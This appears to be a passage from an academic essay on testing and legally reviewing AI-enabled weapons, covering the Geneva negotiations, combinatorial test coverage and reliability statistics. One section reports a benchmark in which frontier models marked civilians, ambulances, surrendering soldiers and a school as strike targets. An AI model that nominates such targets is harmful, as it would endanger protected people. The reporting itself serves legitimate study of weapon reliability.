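How useful the legal questions are depends on the tests that engineers design to answer them. In *New Capabilities in Warfare*, Backstrom and Henderson (2012) argue that lawyers, engineers and operators should work together to review complex weapons. Developers should know the legal principles that will govern the weapon's use. Lawyers should know how forces will use it, so that they can write practical guidelines that account for the technical problems engineers find. Secrecy makes this cooperation harder, because details of a weapon are often highly classified and different people may have clearance for different parts.

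Buchan's view that reviewers need not train as engineers is compatible with this. A lawyer can ask how often a network mistakes ambulances for howitzers without understanding how its weights produce an output. But someone has to ask before the trials, because an engineer who tests only military vehicles will have no results for ambulances. The engineer may also have to tell the lawyer that the claim "rarely misidentifies civilian vehicles" is based on data that included only two types of civilian vehicle.

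Like the certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt describe, a reviewer may want to know about the design as well as the test results. That is compatible with P1, under which the reviewer has to find out how the weapon behaves, because P1 doesn't limit the evidence of behaviour to trial scores.

### The text negotiated in Geneva

States could change the law by agreeing on a new rule, and some have tried. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, with a mandate to formulate by consensus the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding.

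The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contained a ban on using such weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of armed conflict requires. Under a separate list of measures, states "should" use testing and evaluation (including realistic simulations), guidance and training to make sure that people understand the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. The text did not require explainability. This is close to P1, because people are meant to understand what the weapon can do, and testing is how they find out. The word "should" made the list weaker than the ban, and the whole text was provisional until the group agreed on all of it.

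By July 2026 the draft was more demanding. The ICRC described paragraph 32 as banning use when a weapon's effects cannot be anticipated and limited. Paragraphs 38 and 39 covered the weapon's life cycle, including testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and paragraph 39(c) added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC considered these provisions essential, and in its view paragraphs 32 and 39(c) together put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

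This goes further than the rules obviously do. Unpredictable effects can make an attack indiscriminate, so a requirement of predictability follows easily from the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A requirement of explainability doesn't follow in the same way, because a weapon could behave predictably even if nobody can explain why. It would follow if explanation were the only adequate way to predict a learned system's behavior in open surroundings, but that is a claim about evidence.

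When the final session opened on 31 August, Brazil spoke for 39 parties to the convention that considered the draft's main text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Not all of them necessarily cared about explainability. Delegations then debated the wording of the same clause, renumbered 40(c) in the chair's suggested revisions. The following positions come from the United Nations machine transcript of that debate.

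| State | What it wanted | Could a test record alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Keep predictability and reliability | Yes, if the trials support a prediction |
| Australia | Systems "adequately" predictable and explainable, enough to inform human judgement | Perhaps, if a plain description of behaviour counts as an explanation |
| Peru | Keep predictability and reliability, and mention traceability and explainability of the systems' effects | Perhaps, since the explanation would concern effects |
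| Mexico | Keep predictability, explainability and traceability as foundations for human control and accountability | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Performance, behaviour and outputs explainable to people who decide on development and use | Probably not, since outputs would need explaining |

The British position is the clearest challenge to P1, because legal reviewers and commanders could be among those decision-makers. Yet the British delegate also said that none of the terms "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" has a distinct legal meaning. A saliency map might count as an explanation of an output, or the delegation might have wanted something deeper. The delegation proposed no test for whether an explanation was good enough.

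The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, the four terms that had appeared in paragraph 39(c). The change therefore did not favour test evidence over explanation, since it also removed the terms that a defender of testing would want.

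Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, later described what remained. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, he mentions life-cycle measures underpinned by "a requirement" that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This resembles the December wording, in which understanding came from testing and training. But "requirement" was his summary, and it doesn't establish whether the text says "must" or "should".

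A statement by Türkiye hours before adoption partly clarifies the legal force. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye named several paragraphs that used "must", including paragraph 37 on legal reviews and paragraph 32, which in the July draft was the ban on effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Türkiye said its list was not complete, so the absence of a testing paragraph proves little. It also said that "must" reflected each state's existing obligations and created no new ones. On that reading, an explainability clause would have added no new obligation even if it had survived.

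The American position is less clear. Human Rights Watch names the United States and Russia among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but doesn't say who asked for the removal of explainability. States that endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, want methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation to be transparent to their defence staff and open to audit by them. They also want systems to be rigorously tested within well-defined uses. The declaration doesn't require anyone to explain a model's individual outputs, so a state could meet its terms with a well-documented neural network that nobody understands in detail.

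At the convention's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, states gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reported. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 countries supported a binding treaty, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed to binding commitments.

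The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. A state could offer the munition's test record to show that the weapon fell outside such a ban, but it would have to say which conditions the record covered.

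## Describing the operating envelope and measuring how much of it was tested

P3 holds only if testers can describe a weapon's operating envelope precisely and run trials across it. Testers need the description to plan those trials, and commanders need it to know where not to send the weapon. "Farmland in reasonable weather" is too vague for either purpose, since a single flight over a mown field at noon would satisfy it.

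Makers of driverless cars write a similar description, called an operational design domain. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes a definition that covers the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including limits on place, surroundings and time of day, and any road or traffic features that must be present or absent. A robotaxi company can choose one city, drive its streets for months with a person at the wheel, and then carry passengers on the same streets, but an army can seldom practise on the ground where it will fight. A car can also pull over if fog comes down. Engineers could program the munition to turn away from fog, but it would first have to detect the fog, and nobody is monitoring it in case it fails to.

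### Factors and levels

Testers make an envelope precise by dividing it into factors, such as time of day, and giving each factor a list of levels, such as dawn, midday, dusk and night. The list below is invented, but each factor in it could plausibly change what the munition's infrared camera records.

| Factor | Four levels |
|---|---|
| Ground | Ploughed field, pasture, edge of a wood, edge of a village |
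| Season | Spring, summer, autumn, winter |
| Time of day | Dawn, midday, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, overcast, rain, fog |
| Distance to the vehicle | Under 1 km, 1 to 2 km, 2 to 3 km, over 3 km |
| View of the vehicle | Front, side, rear, from above |
| State of the howitzer | Cold, engine idling, just driven, just fired |
| Cover | None, netting, branches, partly behind a wall |
| Nearest other vehicle | None, tractor, truck, ambulance |
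| Obscured air | None, dust, smoke, both |

If the levels of these ten factors can occur in any combination, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. At ten flights a day, testers would need about 287 years to fly each of them once.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) explains that this kind of testing also requires people to divide continuous quantities into a finite set of levels. Poorly chosen boundaries can hide a failure. Safdar and colleagues' detector, for instance, did well at distances up to 2.5 km and badly at 3 km. If testers had treated 2 to 3 km as one level and flown only at 2.2 km, they would have counted that level as tested and missed the poor performance at 3 km.

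### Every pair in 28 trials

Combinatorial testing avoids the million flights by covering every small group of levels, usually every pair, instead of every complete combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels, so there are 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each flight covers 45 of them because it fixes a level for all ten factors.

Any two factors have 16 pairs of levels, so at least 16 trials are needed to cover every pair. For the munition, 28 trials are enough, using a simple design in which the levels of each factor are numbered from 1 to 4.

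1. For five factors at four levels, statisticians have a standard design of 16 trials in which any two factors show all 16 pairs exactly once. Use it for the first five factors.
2. In the same 16 trials, give the sixth factor the same level number as the first, the seventh the same as the second, and so on. This covers every pair except those between a factor and its copy, which have always had matching numbers.
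3. Add 12 trials in which the first five factors all have one number and the other five all have a different one. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to do this, and together they supply the missing pairs.

A test team could fly 28 trials in a few weeks if the weather it needed occurred in that time, except for the winter trials, which can only be flown in winter.

The argument for covering only pairs of conditions comes from ordinary software. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a limited number of interactions between components cause nearly all software failures. If a program crashes whenever it is dusk and foggy, one test at dusk in fog will expose the fault, whatever the other settings are.

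A neural network's mistakes are less consistent. It may recognise one howitzer at dusk in fog and miss the next because the vehicle stands at a slightly different angle. Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for such models. The 28 trials contain 28 × 45 = 1,260 pairs of conditions, counting repeats, so a typical pair appears once or twice. If the munition attacked the wrong thing on one in ten missions at dusk in fog, two trials in those conditions would both go well 81% of the time.

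If all 28 trials go well, testers can conclude that no pair of listed levels makes the weapon fail every time, but not that it rarely fails. The trials also leave most combinations of three or more levels untested. The ten factors have 7,680 triples of levels, and 28 trials can include at most 3,360 of them, or 44%. A mistake that happens only in winter, at dusk, with a tractor nearby might go unseen because no trial combined those three conditions. Covering every triple would take more than 64 trials.

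"Coverage" is therefore ambiguous in a test report. The same 28 flights cover 100% of pairs, at most 44% of triples and less than 0.003% of complete combinations. A legal reviewer who reads "full coverage of the operating envelope" should find out which of these the manufacturer means. The reviewer can have someone measure the coverage even if the testers didn't plan their trials around combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, by Simos, Kleine and colleagues, describes measuring the coverage of existing test sets, with an example of 7,489 tests.

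### Comparing the test record with the mission

A commander doesn't need coverage of the whole envelope, only of the part where the next mission will take place. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a way to compare two sets of data on this basis. Cody and colleagues write it as a formula, which for pairs and for a test record comes to this:

missing share = (pairs that occur in the mission but not in the test record) / (pairs that occur in the mission)

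The result is 0 if testers have tried every pair the mission involves and 1 if they have tried none. If planners expect 300 of the munition's 720 pairs in a search area, and the test record lacks 45 of those, the result is 0.15, or 15%. The calculation also produces a list of the missing pairs, which may be more useful than the percentage. If most of the missing pairs involve ambulances, the commander has a reason to keep the munition away from a field hospital.

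In a presentation, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) describe a case with aircraft in overhead images of California. A model trained on images from the south did worse in the north, but a model trained on images from the north had no such drop in the south. The southern images lacked 12% of the combinations found in the northern ones, while the northern images lacked only 2% of those found in the southern ones. The method would predict this result, but it is one comparison between two data sets. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* reports that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage measures depends heavily on the data.

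The same presentation describes a way to find out which factors belong on the list. The researchers systematically left some conditions out of the training images and checked whether the model performed worse under those conditions. In their aircraft images, biome (the type of natural environment) and hour of day had clear effects, and image resolution had a weaker one. They found no clear effect of the satellite's most slanted viewing angle, which many testers would have put near the top of the list. Such experiments are easy for anyone who has labelled images and can retrain the model. A legal reviewer can't run them, but can ask whether the manufacturer did.

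The researchers also imagine a sponsor with a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. The sponsor uses the model if its coverage is good enough, or another model if that one has better coverage. If gaps remain, the system alerts a person whenever it operates in one of them. Nobody supervises the munition in flight, so this last option would have to become a decision not to launch.

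### Attaching probabilities to the envelope

Coverage gives equal weight to a pair that occurs every day and a pair that occurs once a year. Wiesbrock objects to this, using the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy on average, while one who uses 900 dogs and 100 cats will measure 86%. Both testers handled every picture correctly, but their proportions were wrong for Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs. The right figure for Germany is 90.7%.

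An all-pairs design has a similar defect. Testers try the munition about equally often on each kind of ground, even if the army will hardly ever use it near villages. Wiesbrock concludes that results from such tests can't support claims about accuracy unless testers add information about how often each situation occurs. That is correct, but combinatorial testing is still useful for finding faults, and testers doing that have good reason to try rare pairs more often than they would occur in war. An army can also run separate tests to measure accuracy.

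Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to every part of the envelope, building on the earlier *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024). The first step is an ontology, a structured list of everything that can occur, with its properties and relations. The ontology sorts all possible situations into classes, such as "fog, dawn, pasture, tractor nearby". Each class gets a probability of occurring in use. Testers draw classes at random according to these probabilities, turn each into a concrete scene with exact distances and temperatures, and run the system on it.

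Nobody could write down a million probabilities for the munition by hand. Wiesbrock asks people only to estimate how often each level of a factor occurs, regardless of the other factors, which would take 40 figures here. They also give rules about how factors depend on each other, such as fog being more common at dawn, and an algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities.

Because testers draw the trials at random from a stated distribution, ordinary statistics can indicate when to stop. One of Wiesbrock's stopping rules is:

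n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

Here n is the number of trials, p̂ is the measured failure probability, d is the margin of error, and z is a constant set by the confidence level the testers want (1.96 for 95%). For a failure probability of about 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, the rule requires 1,537 trials. If the contract allows failures on at most 2% of missions, the weapon passes when the measured rate is below 1.5%, which is the limit minus the margin. A stricter limit needs a smaller margin and usually many more trials.

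That is 55 times as many trials as the all-pairs design, so Wiesbrock expects most of them to be simulated. Testers can also reuse old trials by calculating each class's failure rate and weighting it by that class's probability, as in the weighted sum from the four-premise argument. This works only if the old trials include every class that matters, and it changes how certain the result is.

The proposal is still largely untried. Wiesbrock's main demonstration is a model of a railway with weather, signals, stations, woods, one train and two cars on crossing roads. The model doesn't account for drivers slowing down near a crossing. An earlier research project used a rudimentary version to create scenes for testing an obstacle detector. Wiesbrock says the next step is to test the proposal thoroughly on a concrete AI system and compare it with conventional methods.

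A railway operator has timetables, maps and decades of weather records, but an army has no statistics on a future war, and the enemy will decide some of its conditions. A defender of P3 can reply that the army controls part of the distribution, because it chooses where and when to launch. For the rest, it could write down several distributions, such as one for a winter war in forest and one for a summer war on the plains, and report the weighted result for each. A commander would then get a range instead of a single figure. This seems the most honest use of the method, although the range wouldn't cover a kind of war that nobody had imagined.

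### When situations in one class differ

Each class contains many situations, however the testers choose their classes. Wiesbrock therefore states a uniformity hypothesis, under which testers should keep splitting classes until the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each one. If the hypothesis holds, it doesn't matter which dusk or pasture the testers pick. Wiesbrock admits that nobody with realistic resources can define such a division systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

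The danger in a rough model depends on how testers choose trials within a class. Suppose 20% of the munition's missions take place over pasture at dusk. On half of these, low sun warms one side of the vehicles and the munition attacks the wrong thing 21% of the time, compared with 1% on the other half. The true rate for the class is 11%, which adds 2.2 percentage points to the overall chance of a mistaken engagement.

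If the testers fly on a random selection of evenings, they will get close to 11%. The overall figure will be about right, although the commander won't learn that the sun is the problem. But suppose the range has only one safe approach, and vehicles seen from there never have one sunlit side. The testers will measure 1% and count 0.2 points for the class. Further flights along the same approach will make the wrong figure look more certain. The stopping rule can't detect the error because it depends on the sample being random.

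Defenders of P3 can randomise whatever they haven't listed, which is a good partial remedy. Testers can draw the approach, the date and the parking places by lot, so that unlisted conditions vary too. This protects them against any condition that varies on the range, but not against soil, crops or farm machinery that the range doesn't have.

### What people leave off the list

Cody and colleagues showed that a sensible list of factors can fail badly. They trained a network on 9,000 upright pictures of handwritten digits and then tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy was 99% on upright digits, 75% at 30 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees. The researchers had described each picture by three easily named factors: which digit it was, whether digits of that kind have a closed loop, and how much of the picture the ink filled. Coverage measured with only these factors had no correlation with error. Turning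 a 7 on its side barely changes any of them, so coverage did not reflect the drop in accuracy.

They made coverage informative by adding a fourth factor that no person had chosen. They trained an autoencoder, a second neural network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from them. They reduced those numbers to two, plotted every picture as a point in a square, and divided the square into 25 regions, which became the values of the fourth factor. With this factor included, the first network was right on 76% of the digits rotated by 30 degrees whose pairs had all occurred in training, and on 51% of the other digits rotated by 30 degrees.

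Even so, the improved measure would have been a poor guide to safety. At 90 degrees, the network was right on only 21% of the pictures that counted as covered. The figure a commander would want before a mission is the share of pairs in the rotated pictures that were missing from the upright ones. It stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of pairs in the upright pictures that were missing from the rotated ones did rise as accuracy fell.

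A learned factor also has no name. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (2020) used a similar method to reduce pictures of digits to eight numbers, cut each number into three sections, and measured how many of the 3^8 = 6,561 combinations a test set reached. Pictures of a single digit reached between 14% and 30%. Testers can use such a measure to find out that their pictures are too alike. But a commander couldn't follow an instruction in a manual to avoid section 2 of the fifth number, so a learned factor helps with the sampling half of P3 but adds little to the description.

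Others proposed measuring coverage inside the network being tested, which also avoids any list of factors. Software engineers already check that their tests run every line of a program at least once. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues adapted this to neural networks. A neuron is a unit that computes one number from the outputs of earlier units, and a test set covers it if at least one input pushes that number above a chosen threshold:

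neuron coverage = neurons activated at least once / all neurons

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that tests activate. A neuron that no test has activated might respond to something the testers forgot, but this is weaker evidence of a gap than a line of code that never runs, which is certainly untested. Activating a neuron once also tests very little, because its contribution depends on thousands of others. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test inputs designed to raise neuron coverage. They found that higher coverage went with fewer detected errors, less natural inputs and outputs skewed towards particular classes.

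Cody and colleagues report a similar criticism by Li and colleagues, whose initial experiments found no correlation between coverage inside a network and the number of natural inputs it got wrong. Cody and colleagues present their digit experiment as a rebuttal. It shows that coverage can correlate with error, but it measured coverage of the data, not the neurons, and they concede that part of the criticism may hold for methods that look inside the network. Wiesbrock accepts that neuron coverage can point to systematic errors, but not that it can prove a system fit for use. High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence for a weapon reviewer. It also doesn't explain the network, because testers can count a neuron without knowing what it responds to.

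### Models without a fixed task

The munition's network does one job, but a general-purpose vision-language model takes any picture with a written instruction and answers in text, so its makers can't list what users will show it or ask of it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that US forces used large language models in Iran for tasks that included identifying and prioritising targets, and that adoption has far outpaced the ability to test such models for real conditions.

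In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the American evaluation company Vals AI tested how frontier models choose targets. The researchers built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They placed almost 200 camera views in it and asked models to mark targets in images from three kinds of drone. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

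In another test, the researchers used real satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of its responses, while three OpenAI models never marked it.

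These results can't serve as error rates for a weapon. Vals AI did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict. The drone images also come from a single invented battlefield, and nobody has estimated how often its situations occur in war. The study does show that serious mistakes happen in scenes an army could plausibly meet, since a few clear failures are enough to establish that. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, a spokesperson for Anthropic, whose models did worst in the study, said that today's most advanced AI systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

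An army could still write an envelope for one use of such a model. It would fix the version, the camera and the exact wording of the instruction, then apply the same ten factors as for the munition. If operators could type their own instructions, the wording would become an eleventh factor, and nobody could list all its levels. The version has to be fixed because a new one can behave very differently. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, against 92% for Opus 5.5. These figures measure how often the models marked targets, not how accurately, but a test record for the older model would have been a poor guide to the newer one.

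Testers of a general-purpose model would also be unable to compare a mission's conditions with the training data. They can do this for the munition because its engineers know which pictures they used to train it. Developers of general-purpose models train them on vast collections that they seldom publish in full, so an outside tester can't compute which conditions the data lacks. The tester can compare the mission only with trials run for that particular use.

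## How many trials a reliability claim needs

In this section, a trial is one complete flight, and it fails if it ends in a mistaken engagement. Suppose P3 holds, so testers can describe the munition's operating envelope and draw trials from it at random. P2 then requires enough trials to justify a prediction, and that number depends mainly on how small a failure probability the army wants to claim.

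### Flights without a mistake

Let p be the probability that a flight ends in a mistaken engagement. A single flight avoids this with probability 1 − p, and n independent flights all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of good flights would be very unlikely. Testers usually treat a value of p as ruled out if it would have produced their result at most 5% of the time:

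(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

To find out how many flights would rule out a given p, they take logarithms:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so they need 299 flights. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, n flights without a mistake rule out, with 95% confidence, failure probabilities above about 3/n.

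| Failure probability to rule out | Flights needed, all without a mistake | Time at ten flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 300 days |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | 8.2 years |

Fifty successful flights rule out only failure probabilities above about 6%. The 28 flights that cover every pair of conditions would rule out only probabilities above about 10%, even if testers had drawn them at random. Testers could save money by recording the network's choice and recovering the aircraft before it dives, but they would still have to fly every mission.

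If the true failure probability were 1% or more, at most one test programme in 20 would get through 299 flights without a failure. This is called 95% confidence. The figure describes the test procedure, not the chance that this particular weapon's failure probability is below 1%.

Good weapons can also fail the test. A munition with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 299 flights without a mistake only 22% of the time. One with a probability of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. To pass more good weapons, testers can plan 473 flights and allow one mistake, which gives the same 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%. They have to choose the plan in advance, because if they plan 299 flights, see one mistake and then extend the programme to 473, a weapon with a failure probability of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

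### When the formula applies

The formula multiplies the same probability n times, which is valid only if each flight is an independent draw from the conditions of use and the weapon does not change between flights.

Flights on the same day are often not independent. Suppose that on 1% of days the light makes the munition attack the wrong thing on every flight, and that on other days it makes no mistakes, so its overall failure probability is 1%. If testers fit 299 flights into ten days, there is a 90% chance that they miss the problem because none of those days has that light. If they fly once on each of 299 randomly chosen days, that chance falls to 5%.

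The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody could measure how demanding an environment is for software.

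The third condition, that the weapon stays unchanged, no longer holds once engineers correct a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that only a long run without failures seems to give confidence in the repair. Engineers usually correct a neural network by retraining it, which can alter every weight, so it is hard to argue that the earlier flights are still evidence of the weapon's reliability.

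Reliability growth models try to use the earlier results anyway, by extrapolating from the times between successive failures as engineers remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure less than quadrupled. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

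### Thousands of copies of one network

An army might buy thousands of munitions that all run the same network. Testing many of them helps find hardware faults, such as a defect in one battery in 1,000, because each munition has its own battery. But copies of a network with the same weights give the same output for the same picture. Flying 100 munitions past one tractor in the same light therefore reveals little more about recognition than flying one, apart from the effects of small differences in camera and flight path.

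Shared weights also change what a failure probability means in use. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in a day and each has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the mistakes are independent, there will be about ten, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. If they come from bad light on 1% of days, as in the earlier example, there will be 1,000 on a day with bad light and none on any other day. The average is ten a day in both cases, so a reviewer who knows only the average can't tell which kind of weapon this is, although the second could kill a great many civilians before anyone had time to stop the launches.

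Engineers might try to catch mistakes by fitting several separately trained networks and attacking only when most of them agree. Aircraft engineers considered a similar scheme for ordinary software, in which different teams write versions of one program and the versions vote. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, analyse it for three versions. The system fails if at least two of them are wrong about the same input. If each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then:

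chance that the vote is wrong ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a million, votes occur once per second, and errors are independent, the chance of a failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance is between zero and about 1%. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared errors than would be expected if errors were independent.

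Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder than others for every network. Suppose that 2% of the vehicles in a search area are difficult, perhaps because they are half hidden, and that each of two networks misidentifies half of the difficult ones and none of the rest. Each network is then wrong about 1% of vehicles. If their errors are independent among the difficult vehicles, both are wrong about a quarter of those, or one in 200 of all vehicles. That is half the error rate of a single network. If their errors were independent across all vehicles, the rate would fall by a factor of 100, to one in 10,000. A second copy of the same network would not reduce the rate at all, because it would make the same errors.

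### One howitzer in a thousand objects

The earlier example with 3 howitzers and 400 other vehicles showed how precision falls when targets are rare. It falls much further if the network also has to reject sheds, rocks and everything else that the camera passes over. Suppose a search area contains one howitzer per 1,000 objects. The network detects 99% of howitzers and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects. For every 1,000 objects:

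correct nominations = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false nominations = 999 × 0.01 = 9.99

share of nominations that are correct = 0.99 / (0.99 + 9.99) ≈ 9%

Here, about ten in every eleven objects that the network reports as howitzers are something else. On a balanced benchmark, with as many howitzers as other objects, 99% of its howitzer reports would be correct. Researchers balance the classes to get plenty of examples of each.

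Anyone who knows the real mix of objects and has an accurate enough false alarm rate can recalculate the share of correct nominations. For 90% of nominations to be correct in this search area, the network could raise false alarms on only about one in 9,000 objects that aren't howitzers. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 27,000 independent such objects with no false alarms. A balanced benchmark of 1,000 howitzers and 1,000 other objects is far too small, because even a result with no false alarms would only rule out rates above 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, about 25% of nominations would be correct.

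Observing 27,000 objects is easier than flying 27,000 missions, because one flight can pass hundreds of objects. But the objects have to be different, so a test range with the same six tractors parked on it every day is not enough.

### The classic limits on reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone proposed putting neural networks in weapons. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testers would expect to wait more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli found that reliability growth models did not avoid the problem, because finding the last few faults would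 also take impractically long.

They allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that testers can run much faster than in normal use. A neural network runs fast, but testers need new pictures with correct labels, which are slow to collect.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the rate and has seen a program run for time t₀ without failing:

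chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. After 299 flights without a mistake, the munition has roughly an even chance of making at least one in the next 299. This is consistent with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 1%, because a probability of only 0.23% makes a mistake in 299 flights as likely as not.

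A defender of P2 can reply that nobody expects one-in-a-billion reliability from a loitering munition. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple designs that prevent accidents may give less protection against the enemy. They also mention a British guideline that never let nuclear engineers assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that rate would take nearly 30,000 trials, as in the last row of the table above. An army that needs to show only that fewer than 1% of flights end in a mistaken engagement can do so in a month of flying, if it can find suitable conditions. But if it then fires 10,000 munitions, a rate just under 1% would mean almost 100 mistaken engagements.

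The limits also change with technology. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit for all software. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated test runs feasible, but they argue that the doubt then shifts to other things, such as the test oracle (whatever decides whether each output was right). For the munition's network, the oracle is the set of labels on the test pictures. If labellers get one object in 1,000 wrong, a test against their labels can't reliably show an error rate far below that.

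### What driverless cars added

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same formula to cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate for driverless cars is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

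If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a company would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries would take only 3.9 million failure-free miles.

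Driverless taxis have since covered enough miles to provide evidence about injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons between human drivers and cars run by the American company Waymo. Over 7.1 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. A follow-up in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles, enough to compare eleven groups of crash types separately. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

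According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population. Waymo reported passing 200 million miles in February 2026, still short of the 275 million needed to support a claim about deaths, and that figure assumes no deaths along the way.

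Waymo's evidence is the best support for P2 in the driving literature because it comes from outcomes and does not require anyone to explain the cars' neural networks. But Waymo could collect that evidence on the streets where it planned to operate, whereas most of the munition's flights in real conditions would take place in a war, after the legal review.

In peacetime, an army could put a weapon's camera and neural network on unarmed aircraft, fly them over its own countryside for years and record what the weapon would have attacked. This could produce strong evidence about how often the weapon would mistake tractors and ambulances for targets, but much less about how it would handle wrecks and decoys or perform over another continent's countryside.

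### Combining trials with prior grounds

The calculation that gives 299 flights uses no prior knowledge of the munition. Usually someone knows something about it, and a Bayesian calculation can use that knowledge to reduce the number of flights. But a standard Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few people hold beliefs that detailed, so assessors tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve, which may contain assumptions they would reject if they noticed them.

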